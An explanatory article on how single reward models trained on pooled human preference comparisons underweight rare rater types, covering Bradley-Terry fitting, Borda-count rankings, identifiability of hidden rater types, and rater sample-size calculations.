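# Learning reward models from pooled human preferences when a minority rater type is rare

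## What a single reward model learns from raters who disagree

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a response from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build reward models from comparisons, each of which asks a person (a rater) which of two responses to a prompt is better. They adjust the reward model until the responses that raters preferred tend to score higher, and they use the scores to train the language model.

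The usual method pools all raters' comparisons and fits one reward model to them, as if all raters wanted the same thing. Raters often differ, with some preferring short answers and others thorough ones, and they disagree more deeply on politics or religion. If only a small share of raters have a particular preference, their comparisons barely change the model's scores, and there may also be too few of those comparisons to fit a second reward model. Research on this problem draws on the statistics of hidden groups and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways of combining preferences.

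### From comparisons to a trained language model

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each response $y$ has a reward $r(y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number, here the gap between two rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give each option a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.39 gives the option with the higher reward a probability of 0.8. The log-odds of a choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the gap in reward. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the gaps and the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only relative to one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning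 from Human Feedback*.

To fit the rewards, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the choices they observed,

$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y^-$ the other one. In practice, Liu and colleagues explain, they take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach one that outputs a single number. If the rest of the network stays fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

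Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### Rater types and the pooled choice

A rater type is a group of raters who share one reward function. Suppose type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the raters and has reward $r_k$. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ as an average over types:

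$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(y) - r_k(y')\big).$$

This is the mixture formula. It averages the probabilities after $\sigma$ is applied, which causes most of the problems described below. Shirali and colleagues prove that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry models match no single Bradley-Terry model, whatever its rewards.

Types differ in what they want, which is separate from how carefully they answer. Liu and colleagues review models in which all raters share one reward but each has a multiplier on the reward gap, high for a reliable rater and low for a careless one. A careless rater might pick the better response 60% of the time and a careful one 80%. But no positive multiplier will make a rater pick the worse response most of the time, as a rater of an opposed type does.

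How much of this a developer can see depends on what the data record. Anonymous data don't show who answered each comparison. Linked data show which comparisons came from the same rater, for example through a rater number, but not the rater's type. Data labelled by type also include the type, so a developer could sort the comparisons by type and fit a separate reward model to each group. Whether anyone can recover hidden types from anonymous or linked data is a separate question. The standard single fit ignores rater numbers even when they are available.

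Take 10,000 raters, of whom 100, or 1%, belong to a minority type. On a certain comparison between responses A and B, a majority rater picks A with probability 0.8 and a minority rater picks A with probability 0.2. The mixture formula gives a pooled chance of

$$0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.794.$$

A reward model fitted to the majority alone would put A ahead by 1.39 in log-odds, and one fitted to the minority alone would put A behind by 1.39. The pooled fit puts A ahead by 1.35. The minority's hundred raters therefore moved the result by 0.04, when matching their own preferences would have required a move of 2.77. The fitted gap changes sign only if the minority share passes one half.

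On this comparison, the pooled model gives a majority rater an average loss of 0.5005, barely above the 0.5004 from a model fitted to the majority alone. A minority rater's average loss is 1.31, much worse than the 0.69 from a coin flip. Because minority raters are rare, their high loss adds little to the total loss that the fit minimizes.

### Ranking by Borda count

With only two responses, the single reward model reproduces the pooled chance that a rater prefers one to the other. With three or more, it usually can't match the pooled chances for every pair at once, so the fit is a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers a given response to a randomly drawn alternative.

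Their proof assumes that all pairs are equally likely to come up. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version for any way of sampling the alternatives, and trace the key identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero. Written out, that condition is

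$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y),$$

with $z$ drawn from the sampled alternatives. So the model gets each response's average win rate right, whatever it does to the individual pairs. Raising $r(y)$ always raises the left-hand side, and therefore a higher Borda count means a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called X, Y and Z, and in effect three types of rater. Each rater always picks the response they value more.

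| Share of raters | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer X to Y, and 60% prefer X to Z. X also has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z. But 90% of raters prefer Y to Z. If the three responses come up equally often, and a response against itself counts as a tie, the Borda counts are 0.57 for X, 0.60 for Y and 0.33 for Z, so Y gets the highest reward. Solving the equations above puts Y about 0.15 ahead of X, so the model predicts that 46% of raters prefer X to Y, when 60% do.

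The order also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. With the same numbers and the same rater preferences, X comes first if Z makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, and Y comes first if Z makes up more. Y's advantage comes entirely from beating Z so often, and it grows the more raters see Z. The dependence on sampling remains even with infinitely many comparisons. A few extra paraphrases of Z would be enough to put Y first. Halpern and colleagues stress how easily this happens with language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of one answer.

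Shirali and colleagues tested whether sampling can change the Borda ranking in real data, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys and treating the answer options as the responses to be ranked. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and computed the Borda counts under different sampling. Respondents had not compared pairs of options, so the choice probabilities come from a model of their answers. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136. In half the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change it. They also show that DPO ranks by Borda count, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

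The theorem is idealised because it lets each response's reward be set independently, while a real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for every prompt. The theorem is probably best read as describing the target that training moves the model towards.

### What Borda count does to a rare type

Under Borda count, an option can lose even when a majority ranks it first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first and red second, the other two rank red first, and red wins. Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, which can benefit a sizeable minority.

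A type with a 1% share has much less to hope for. The Borda count is an average over raters, so in the running example it splits into

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = 0.99\,\mathrm{Borda}_{\text{maj}}(y) + 0.01\,\mathrm{Borda}_{\text{min}}(y).$$

The second term can differ by at most 0.01 between two responses, so the minority can reverse the majority's ranking of them only if the majority's Borda counts for the two are within about 0.01 of each other.

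The fitted model can side with the majority even when the minority's preferences are much stronger. Shirali and colleagues give a case in which 90% of raters slightly favour one response, with a reward of 1 against 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. The average reward clearly favours the inoffensive response. In the comparisons, however, the offended raters simply pick the inoffensive response almost every time, and they would have produced almost the same data if their reward for the offensive one were −5. The pooled chance of choosing the offensive response is 0.56, so the fitted model ranks it first. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives the same effect for linear rewards and normally distributed features. In that setting, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the raters' own weights, in which each rater counts in proportion to the average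 slope of $\sigma$ at that rater's reward gaps. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and nearly zero at a gap of ten, so raters with stronger preferences count less in the average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more everyday example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss to the few who need it. They also note that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving strong preferences less weight isn't always a fault.

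Some developers remove even the 1% by collecting several votes on each comparison and keeping only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to these labels replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the running example, with a large enough panel, every label would be "A", and the hundred minority raters would have no effect on them.

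Training the language model then magnifies whatever reward gap remains. In the idealised solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of one response over another are the original model's odds multiplied by $e^{\beta \Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ grows as the penalty on drifting from the original model weakens. In the running example, if the original odds are even, the trained model gives A with probability 0.794 at $\beta = 1$, the same as the pooled raters, and more than 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ grows without bound, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, all of the probability goes to the response with the highest Borda count.

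### The size of the mismatch

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how badly a single reward model must fit a given type. (The title refers to their remedy, which trains for the worst-off group.) They take a reward that is linear in the response's features, with weights $\phi^*$ when fitted to the pool and $\phi_u^*$ when fitted to type $u$ alone, and prove that

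$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\pi_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is type $u$'s share and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of a feature vector. With two types, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.6 in the running example. With more types, $\epsilon$ is how much further type $u$ lies from some reference group than any other type does.

The minority's choice probability differs from the pooled one by $(1-\pi_u)\,\epsilon$. In the running example, this is $0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$, the gap between 0.794 and 0.2. Because there is a limit to how fast choice probabilities can change as the weights change, the pooled weights must also differ from the minority's.

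The bound grows as the share shrinks, but only slightly once a type is already rare. Reducing the share from 50% to 10% raises the factor $1-\pi_u$ from 0.5 to 0.9, while reducing it from 10% to 1% adds only 0.09. The bound is also too loose to be a good guide to the size of the mismatch. In the running example, the log-odds differ by 2.74, so the weights must differ by at least $1.37/D$, but the formula guarantees a difference of only about $0.15/D$. The proof also assumes that the fitted model reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly. This holds for a single comparison, where the bound is sound evidence that a mismatch must exist, but it failed for X, Y and Z above.

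Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment is more useful for judging the size of the effect. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, play two groups of users in place of human raters. One group was to choose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other was to choose responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices and measured how often it agreed with each group on test data. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

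| Ratio of users | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is below chance. Most of the fall comes between 1:1 and 2:1, as expected if the larger group decides the sign of each contested comparison. The weighted column is worrying because a developer who tested the 10:1 model on users in the same mix would see an accuracy of 0.689, slightly better than at 1:1, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

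The harm carried over to the language model trained on the 10:1 reward model. GPT-4 judged its responses better than the untrained model's in 55% of comparisons on the majority's criterion and 45% on the minority's, so by that measure the minority would have been better off without the training.

The experimenters designed these two personas to clash, and the smallest share they tried was 1 in 11, about nine times the 1% in the running example. Newer results do point the same way. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry baseline reached 87.9% accuracy for majority users and 56.7% for minority users on the Personal-LLM benchmark, and 78.8% and 31.5% on DSP. The paper also tests reward models that take information about the individual user as input, which should be able to score responses differently for different users. One of these, GPO, was even less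 accurate for minority users on Personal-LLM, at 34.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which is still summed over the whole data set and so still follows the most common preferences.

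## What pooled choices can and cannot reveal about hidden types

To fit a second reward model for the minority, a developer first has to find the minority in the pooled data. More comparisons don't always help, because two different populations of raters can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. A quantity is identifiable if infinitely many observations would determine it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether someone who knew the exact probability of every pattern of answers could work out the sizes and preferences of the hidden groups. If not, no estimation method will reliably recover the true values, however large the sample. Even when the groups are identifiable, the sample required may be too large to collect.

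One harmless ambiguity is which type gets which name. A model with 99% of raters in type 1 and 1% in type 2 makes the same predictions if the two types swap names. Statisticians call this label swapping and ignore it.

### Opposed raters and coin-flippers

Identifiability fails in the running example. Suppose that the 100 minority raters have exactly opposite values, so that whatever reward gap a majority rater sees between two responses, a minority rater sees the same gap with the sign reversed. The pooled chance of picking A is 0.794. Now take a different population, with 9,800 majority raters and 200 people who have no preferences at all and flip a coin each time:

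$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.794.$$

The match doesn't depend on the figure of 0.8. The logistic function satisfies $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, which makes $\sigma(t) - \tfrac12$ an odd function: reversing the sign of $t$ reverses its sign too. If a majority rater's reward gap on some comparison is $t$, then

$$(1-\pi)\,\sigma(t) + \pi\,\sigma(-t) = (1-2\pi)\,\sigma(t) + 2\pi \cdot \tfrac12.$$

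The left side describes a share $\pi$ of opposed raters, and the right side describes a share $2\pi$ of coin-flippers. The two sides are equal for every $t$, and therefore for every comparison on every prompt, so a wider range of prompts won't distinguish the two populations. Assuming that all raters follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't help either, since a coin-flipper is a Bradley-Terry rater who gives every response the same reward.

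A developer would want to treat these two populations very differently, because one includes 100 people whose values the model is being trained against, while the other includes 200 people whose choices are noise that could safely be discarded. Mixtures of the two, such as 50 opposed raters and 100 coin-flippers, fit the data equally well. So do 10,000 majority raters who each lose concentration and click at random on 2% of comparisons. Even a developer who knew the majority's rewards could conclude only that the share of opposed raters is between zero and 1%.

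The minority's values are as hard to identify as its size. Because $\sigma(t) - \tfrac12$ is odd, equal shares of raters with exactly opposite reward functions cancel out in anonymous two-way choices. The data therefore depend only on the share of raters who hold each reward function minus the share who hold its exact opposite. In the running example, this difference is 0.98 for the majority's reward function, and any two equal and opposite groups could make up the remaining 2%. For example, 1% who love long answers and 1% who hate them would produce the same data as the actual minority.

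Anonymous data can show that the raters aren't all of one Bradley-Terry type. Suppose a majority rater picks response A over B with probability 0.8, and B over C with probability 0.8. If 1% of raters have the opposite preferences, or if 2% flip coins, both pooled probabilities fall to 0.794. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along the chain, so these figures would imply a 0.937 chance of picking A over C. The actual pooled chance is 0.932 in either case. With enough comparisons, a developer could detect this discrepancy but still wouldn't know whether opposed raters or coin-flippers had caused it.

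### Impossibility results for anonymous data

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one two-way choice per rater cannot identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many raters. They assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights $\beta$ that differ from rater to rater. In their proof, half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$. Every pooled probability is then exactly 0.5, whatever $\beta$ is, which is the coin-flipper equivalence at $\pi = \tfrac12$. A population divided over politeness therefore produces the same data as one divided over length, or one in which nobody has any preference.

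One counterexample is enough to prove the lemma, even one that sounds as contrived as a perfectly balanced population. But non-identifiability is the normal case when tastes vary continuously and the distribution has any substantial overlap between weights $\beta$ and their opposites $-\beta$. In a bell-shaped distribution, for example, some raters sit near every $\beta$ and some near every $-\beta$. Moving equal numbers of raters from one such opposed pair of positions to another changes the distribution without changing any choice probability.

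Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reliably show even which response has the higher average reward. Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time. If all raters are alike, A's reward is higher by 0.41. But the 60% could also come from a population in which 80% of raters pick A about three-quarters of the time and the other 20% pick it once in a thousand comparisons. In that case, B's average reward is higher by 0.50.

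One of Shirali and colleagues' proofs dilutes raters who have preferences with raters who are indifferent. If every original rater's rewards are multiplied by 100 and these raters become 1% of a population that is otherwise indifferent, the average rewards stay the same. But every pooled choice probability is now within 0.005 of 0.5, because the 1% can shift it by at most that much. A larger multiplier, with a correspondingly smaller share of these raters, brings the data as close to coin flips as desired without changing the average ranking. This argument is partly about sample size, since their definition of learning lets the required sample depend on the average rewards but not on how rewards vary between raters. In another of their proofs, half the raters pick a response with probability $\tfrac23 + \tau$ and the other half with probability $\tfrac23 - \tau$. The pooled probability is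 exactly $\tfrac23$ for every $\tau$, but the average reward gap grows with $\tau$.

They also show that no M-estimator can in general recover the variance of the reward gap across raters from anonymous data. Knowing this variance would allow a partial correction to DPO. An M-estimator is the value that minimises a sum of losses, one for each data point, and most reward models are fitted this way. In anonymous data each loss involves a single choice, so its expected value depends on the raters only through the pooled probability. Two populations with the same pooled probabilities must therefore lead to the same estimate. In the running example, the true variance is 0.076 with opposed raters and 0.038 with coin-flippers.

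A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, would need to tell those two populations apart. Maximising average reward alone wouldn't require this, because the average gap is 1.36 in both.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the Bradley-Terry model and work out everything that a single pooled probability allows. They score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define three quantities for each comparison:

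- $\mu$ is the average score over all raters.
- $\tau$ is the variance, from one rater to another, of a rater's own long-run average score. They call it persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers in which the rater really has no strict preference, and picks at random because the form demands a choice.

Anonymous two-way data fix $\mu$. Every combination of the other two is possible as long as

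$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

A pooled probability of 0.794 corresponds to $\mu = 0.588$, so $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.412 and $\tau$ anything up to 0.654. At one extreme, 79.4% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. At another, 41.2% of the answers are coin flips and the rest are firm choices of A. The true value of $\tau$ in the running example is only 0.014. The range is wide partly because Saravanan and colleagues assume nothing that connects one comparison to another. A Bradley-Terry model connects them and so rules out many of these explanations, but it can't rule out that some raters choose at random.

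### Why two Bradley-Terry types can still be identifiable

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), calls mixtures of Bradley-Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze". One open question was whether anonymous pairs could ever identify a mixture of two types. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), proved that with exactly two types and at least five responses, the pooled probabilities for all pairs determine both reward functions and the minority share, except in a set of cases with measure zero. The paper calls this generic identifiability.

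Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns shows why five responses is a natural threshold. With $n$ responses, each of the two types has $n-1$ free rewards, and the share adds one more unknown, for $2n-1$ in total. Each pair of responses gives one equation, for $n(n-1)/2$ in total. Four responses therefore give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine.

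A surplus of equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution when the equations are nonlinear, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomials and use algebraic geometry. Their general theorem covers polynomial systems that have at least a certain number of solutions for almost all parameter values. If such a system has exactly that number at one suitably chosen point, it has exactly that number almost everywhere. Here the number is two, the true answer and its label-swapped copy. They checked one such point with computer algebra software, using a mixture of five responses with shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Each additional response adds linear equations for its own two rewards, so the result extends to any larger number of responses.

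This doesn't contradict the coin-flipper equivalence, because exactly opposed types belong to the exceptional set. With five responses, describing two opposed types takes five numbers (four rewards and a share), while describing two unrestricted types takes nine, so two types chosen at random have zero probability of being exactly opposed. Zhang and colleagues give another exception, with two equally large types. In one population, the first type likes responses 1 and 2 and the second type dislikes both. In the other, the first type likes response 1 and dislikes response 2, and the second type does the reverse. In both populations, the pooled choice probability is 0.5 for every pair.

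The cancellation of opposites also suggests why identification is possible when no rater has an exact opposite and nobody answers by coin flip. The differences in share then add up to 100%, which leaves no raters to form a hidden cancelling pair. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) cites earlier econometric proofs for two-way choices that rely on a similar restriction, called a half-space condition. This condition puts all raters' weights on one side of a plane through zero, which excludes opposites.

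Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis, since one is unlikely to run into the exceptional cases. They note that researchers had used models of this kind for decades, for example to classify bacteria, despite knowing that some parameter values weren't identifiable. The argument is good if the true parameters have no particular tendency to fall in the exceptional set. It is weaker for people who disagree about values, because two sides of a divisive issue may well hold nearly opposite preferences.

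The types are still hard to tell apart when their preferences are only nearly opposite. If a minority rater picks A with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the pooled chance rises from 0.794 to 0.795. The minority is no longer an exact mirror image, and the types may be identifiable in theory, but the coin-flipper explanation is off by only a tenth of a percentage point on that comparison. Rarity makes this worse, because changing the preferences of a 1% minority can't move any pooled probability by more than 0.01. A population with a very rare type is therefore always close to an exceptional case in which the type doesn't exist and its rewards could be anything. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a manageable number of comparisons would be enough to estimate the types, and their proof covers only two types.

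### Several answers from the same rater

Linked data are much more informative. The simplest version asks a rater the same question twice. If the two answers are independent once the rater's type is fixed, Saravanan and colleagues show that their covariance equals the persistent disagreement:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}\big).$$

For a rater with long-run average score $m$, the expected product of the two answers is $m^2$. Averaging $m^2$ over raters and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the variance of $m$. The chance that two different raters disagree therefore exceeds the chance that one rater gives two different answers by $\tau/2$.

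In the running example, two different raters disagree 32.7% of the time. If the minority is opposed, every rater has a 32.0% chance of contradicting their own earlier answer. If there are 200 coin-flippers instead, the average chance is 32.4%. Asking raters the same question again can therefore distinguish the two cases, at least in principle.

They don't identify the types, though. The same $\tau$ of 0.014 would arise in a population with no rare type, where half the raters picked A with probability 0.734 and half with probability 0.854. A developer should also be wary of using $\tau$ to decide whether disagreement is worth acting on. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues recommend personalisation only where $\tau$ exceeds 0.15. They chose that cut-off for illustration, but a 1% minority could never reach it. Even if every rater were perfectly consistent and the minority always disagreed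 with the majority, $\tau$ would be only 0.04, and a developer following the rule would treat the minority as noise.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for people, who may remember their earlier answers. If every rater repeated their first answer, the estimated $\tau$ would be 0.654, the highest possible value, regardless of the raters' real preferences. Shirali and colleagues avoid repeats by using two different comparisons from each rater. They train a model to predict the two answers jointly, then evaluate it as if the two comparisons were the same. They convert the result into a variance of rewards using a first-order approximation, which works badly when a few raters are far from the average. In the running example, it gives 0.135 instead of the true 0.076.

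Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting raters abstain identifies $\alpha$, the share of answers with no strict preference behind them, and that a developer needs both repeats and abstentions to identify all three quantities. If the 200 coin-flippers are truly indifferent and press a "no preference" button, 2% of answers will be abstentions, compared with none from the opposed population. But people who click at random out of boredom probably won't press the button, and they are the ones a developer would most like to screen out.

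A third answer per rater is enough to recover two types. Suppose every rater answers the same three comparisons, and let $X_i$ be 1 if the rater picks the first response in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise. Write $d_i$ for the minority's probability of doing so minus the majority's. If answers are independent within each type, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{3}\big(X_i - \mathbb{E}X_i\big)\Big] = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,d_1 d_2 d_3.$$

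Squaring the three-way moment and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every $d_i$ and leaves

$$\frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

This ratio determines the minority share, up to label swapping. It is 97 for the 1% opposed minority and 47 for the 2% coin-flipping minority. With the share known, the covariances and the three-way moment give the differences $d_i$. The overall averages then give each type's choice probabilities.

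Two answers aren't enough, because they have four possible patterns, and so three free probabilities, while a two-type model has five unknowns: the minority's share, plus two choice probabilities for each type. Three answers give seven free probabilities and seven unknowns. Allman and colleagues apply Joseph Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables to confirm that the solution for two types is unique if both shares are positive and the types differ on each of the three comparisons. Exactly opposed types meet this condition as long as the majority isn't indifferent on any of the three.

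For $r$ types, they show that $2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1$ two-way answers are generically enough, so five are generically enough for three or four types. Counting unknowns is not a reliable way to tell how many answers are enough. They cite a model with three types and four two-way answers that has 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities but infinitely many solutions.

The theorem assumes that the number of types is known and that raters of the same type are alike. It guarantees recovery of preferences only on the comparisons that raters answered. If some majority raters are more careful than others, their answers will be correlated for a reason unrelated to the minority, and a two-type model may fit the careless raters as a type with different values.

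Still, three answers per rater is far fewer than learning each rater's preferences individually would require. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a single rater's choice probabilities determine $\beta$ if the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. That takes at least as many comparisons as there are features, which for a realistic reward model is far more than one person could answer. Sharing information between raters of the same type greatly reduces the number of comparisons each rater must answer.

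If choices can't be linked to the raters who made them, response times can help, because they carry information about how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines response times with anonymous choices to estimate the population's average preference, though not to recover the types. Shirali and colleagues proved that this average can't be estimated from the choices alone.

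### Choices among three responses

Identification is also possible with a single anonymous answer per rater, if each rater picks the best of three responses instead of the better of two. This result comes from *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012), an econometrics paper about consumers who put different weights on product characteristics. Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to raters.

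A short calculation shows what the third response adds. Let one response have reward $u$ for a particular rater, and let the alternatives have reward zero. For small $u$, the chance that the rater picks it is

$$\frac{e^u}{e^u + 1} = \frac12 + \frac{u}{4} - \frac{u^3}{48} + \cdots \quad \text{(one alternative)},$$

$$\frac{e^u}{e^u + 2} = \frac13 + \frac{2u}{9} + \frac{u^2}{27} + \cdots \quad \text{(two alternatives)}.$$

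The two-way formula has no $u^2$ term, or any other even power beyond the constant, so averaging over raters reveals the mean of $u$ but not the mean of $u^2$. The $u^2$ term would distinguish opposed raters from coin-flippers, because an opposed rater has the same $u^2$ as a majority rater, while a coin-flipper has $u^2 = 0$. The three-way formula includes this term. With unlimited data, a researcher could vary the features slightly around zero and recover every moment of the distribution of $\beta$ in turn. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* develops this approach for a wider class of choice models.

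As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has four conditions:

- The moments of $\beta$ don't grow too fast, so that together they determine the whole distribution. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
- The features of the responses vary over an open region that includes zero, which means small changes in every direction.
- The raters' weights are independent of the features they see, so the developer can't show some responses mainly to one type.
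- Each choice has at least three alternatives.

The theorem doesn't require a developer to know how many types there are, or even to assume that raters fall into types. Fox and colleagues also need only local variation in the features, whereas related work relied on very large variation. But the theorem does require the reward to be linear in known features. Real reward models learn their own features from text, and Chidambaram and colleagues list the extension beyond linear rewards as an open question.

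Choices among three responses add only a little information about a rare type. If the running example also includes a response C that every rater values the same as B, a majority rater picks A from the three with probability 0.667, an opposed rater with probability 0.111, and a coin-flipper with probability 0.333. The pooled probability of picking A is then 0.6611 with 1% opposed raters and 0.6600 with 2% coin-flippers, a difference of 0.0011.

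*Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) gives a more general reason for caution. It proves that under the conditions of Fox and colleagues, the cumulative distribution function of the weights is identified only "irregularly". In practice, this rules out the usual rate of improvement, at which quadrupling the sample halves the error. The size of a minority is often a value of that function, namely the share of raters whose weight on some feature falls below a cut-off. Assuming a small, fixed number of types can restore the usual rate, but the answer then depends on that assumption.

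Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users who each gave one answer. They took 990 short phrases describing behaviour from MPI, a personality data set that scores each phrase as −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. They then defined three personality types by their weights on those traits. Types 1 and 2 were exact opposites and each made up 30% of the users, while type 3 made up the other 40%. Each user picked the phrase that suited them best, following the Bradley-Terry model when there were two options and its three-way version when there were three.

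The main method was an expectation-maximization (EM) procedure, which alternates between estimating users' types and refitting a language model for each type. A simpler baseline grouped users by k-means clustering, and another trained a single model on all users. For each type, the table shows the accuracy of the trained model that suited it best.

| Method | Type 1 (30%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
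|---|---|---|---|
| EM, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM, two-way choices | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Clustering, three-way choices | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| Clustering, two-way choices | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| One model for all users | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| True types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

With two-way choices, the EM procedure did little better than chance for the opposed types, 1 and 2. Theory predicts this, because their choices cancel out and leave the same data as if 60% of raters chose at random. Three-way choices raised accuracy by 7 points for type 1 and 3 points for type 2, but both remained far below what the method achieved with the true types and plenty of data.

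Under EM, accuracy for type 3 was slightly lower with three-way choices (0.634) than with two-way choices (0.651), and the single model beat both. This is probably because the preferences of types 1 and 2 cancel in two-way data, so only type 3's preferences influence a model. Chidambaram and colleagues describe EM with three-way choices as the best combination on both accuracy and reward margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the response the user chose. For type 3, it was best only on reward margin, which rose from 0.585 to 0.729.

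The gains for the opposed types fit the theory, but a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, which could account for some of the improvement. The smallest type in the experiment was also thirty times as common as the minority in the running example.

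## Calculating how many raters and comparisons are needed

Identifiability assumes infinitely many observations, but a developer with a budget needs to know how many raters to recruit and how many comparisons to give each one. For one comparison in the running example, the developer needs from about 25,000 to 2.5 million raters, depending mainly on whether the data show who belongs to the minority.

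Each calculation below finds how many raters or comparisons are needed to estimate the minority's probability of picking A to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, when the true probability is 0.2. The calculations assume that the developer draws raters at random, that raters of the same type are alike, and that a rater's answers are independent given their type. In practice, all three assumptions are violated, usually in ways that increase the number needed, so the figures are roughly minimums.

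### Recruiting any minority raters at all

Each randomly drawn rater has a 0.99 chance of belonging to the majority, so $n$ raters include no minority rater with probability $0.99^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one,

$$1 - 0.99^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = \frac{-2.996}{-0.01005} = 298.1,$$

which means 299 raters. Since $\ln(1-\pi)$ is close to $-\pi$ for a small share, the general rule is about $3/\pi$.

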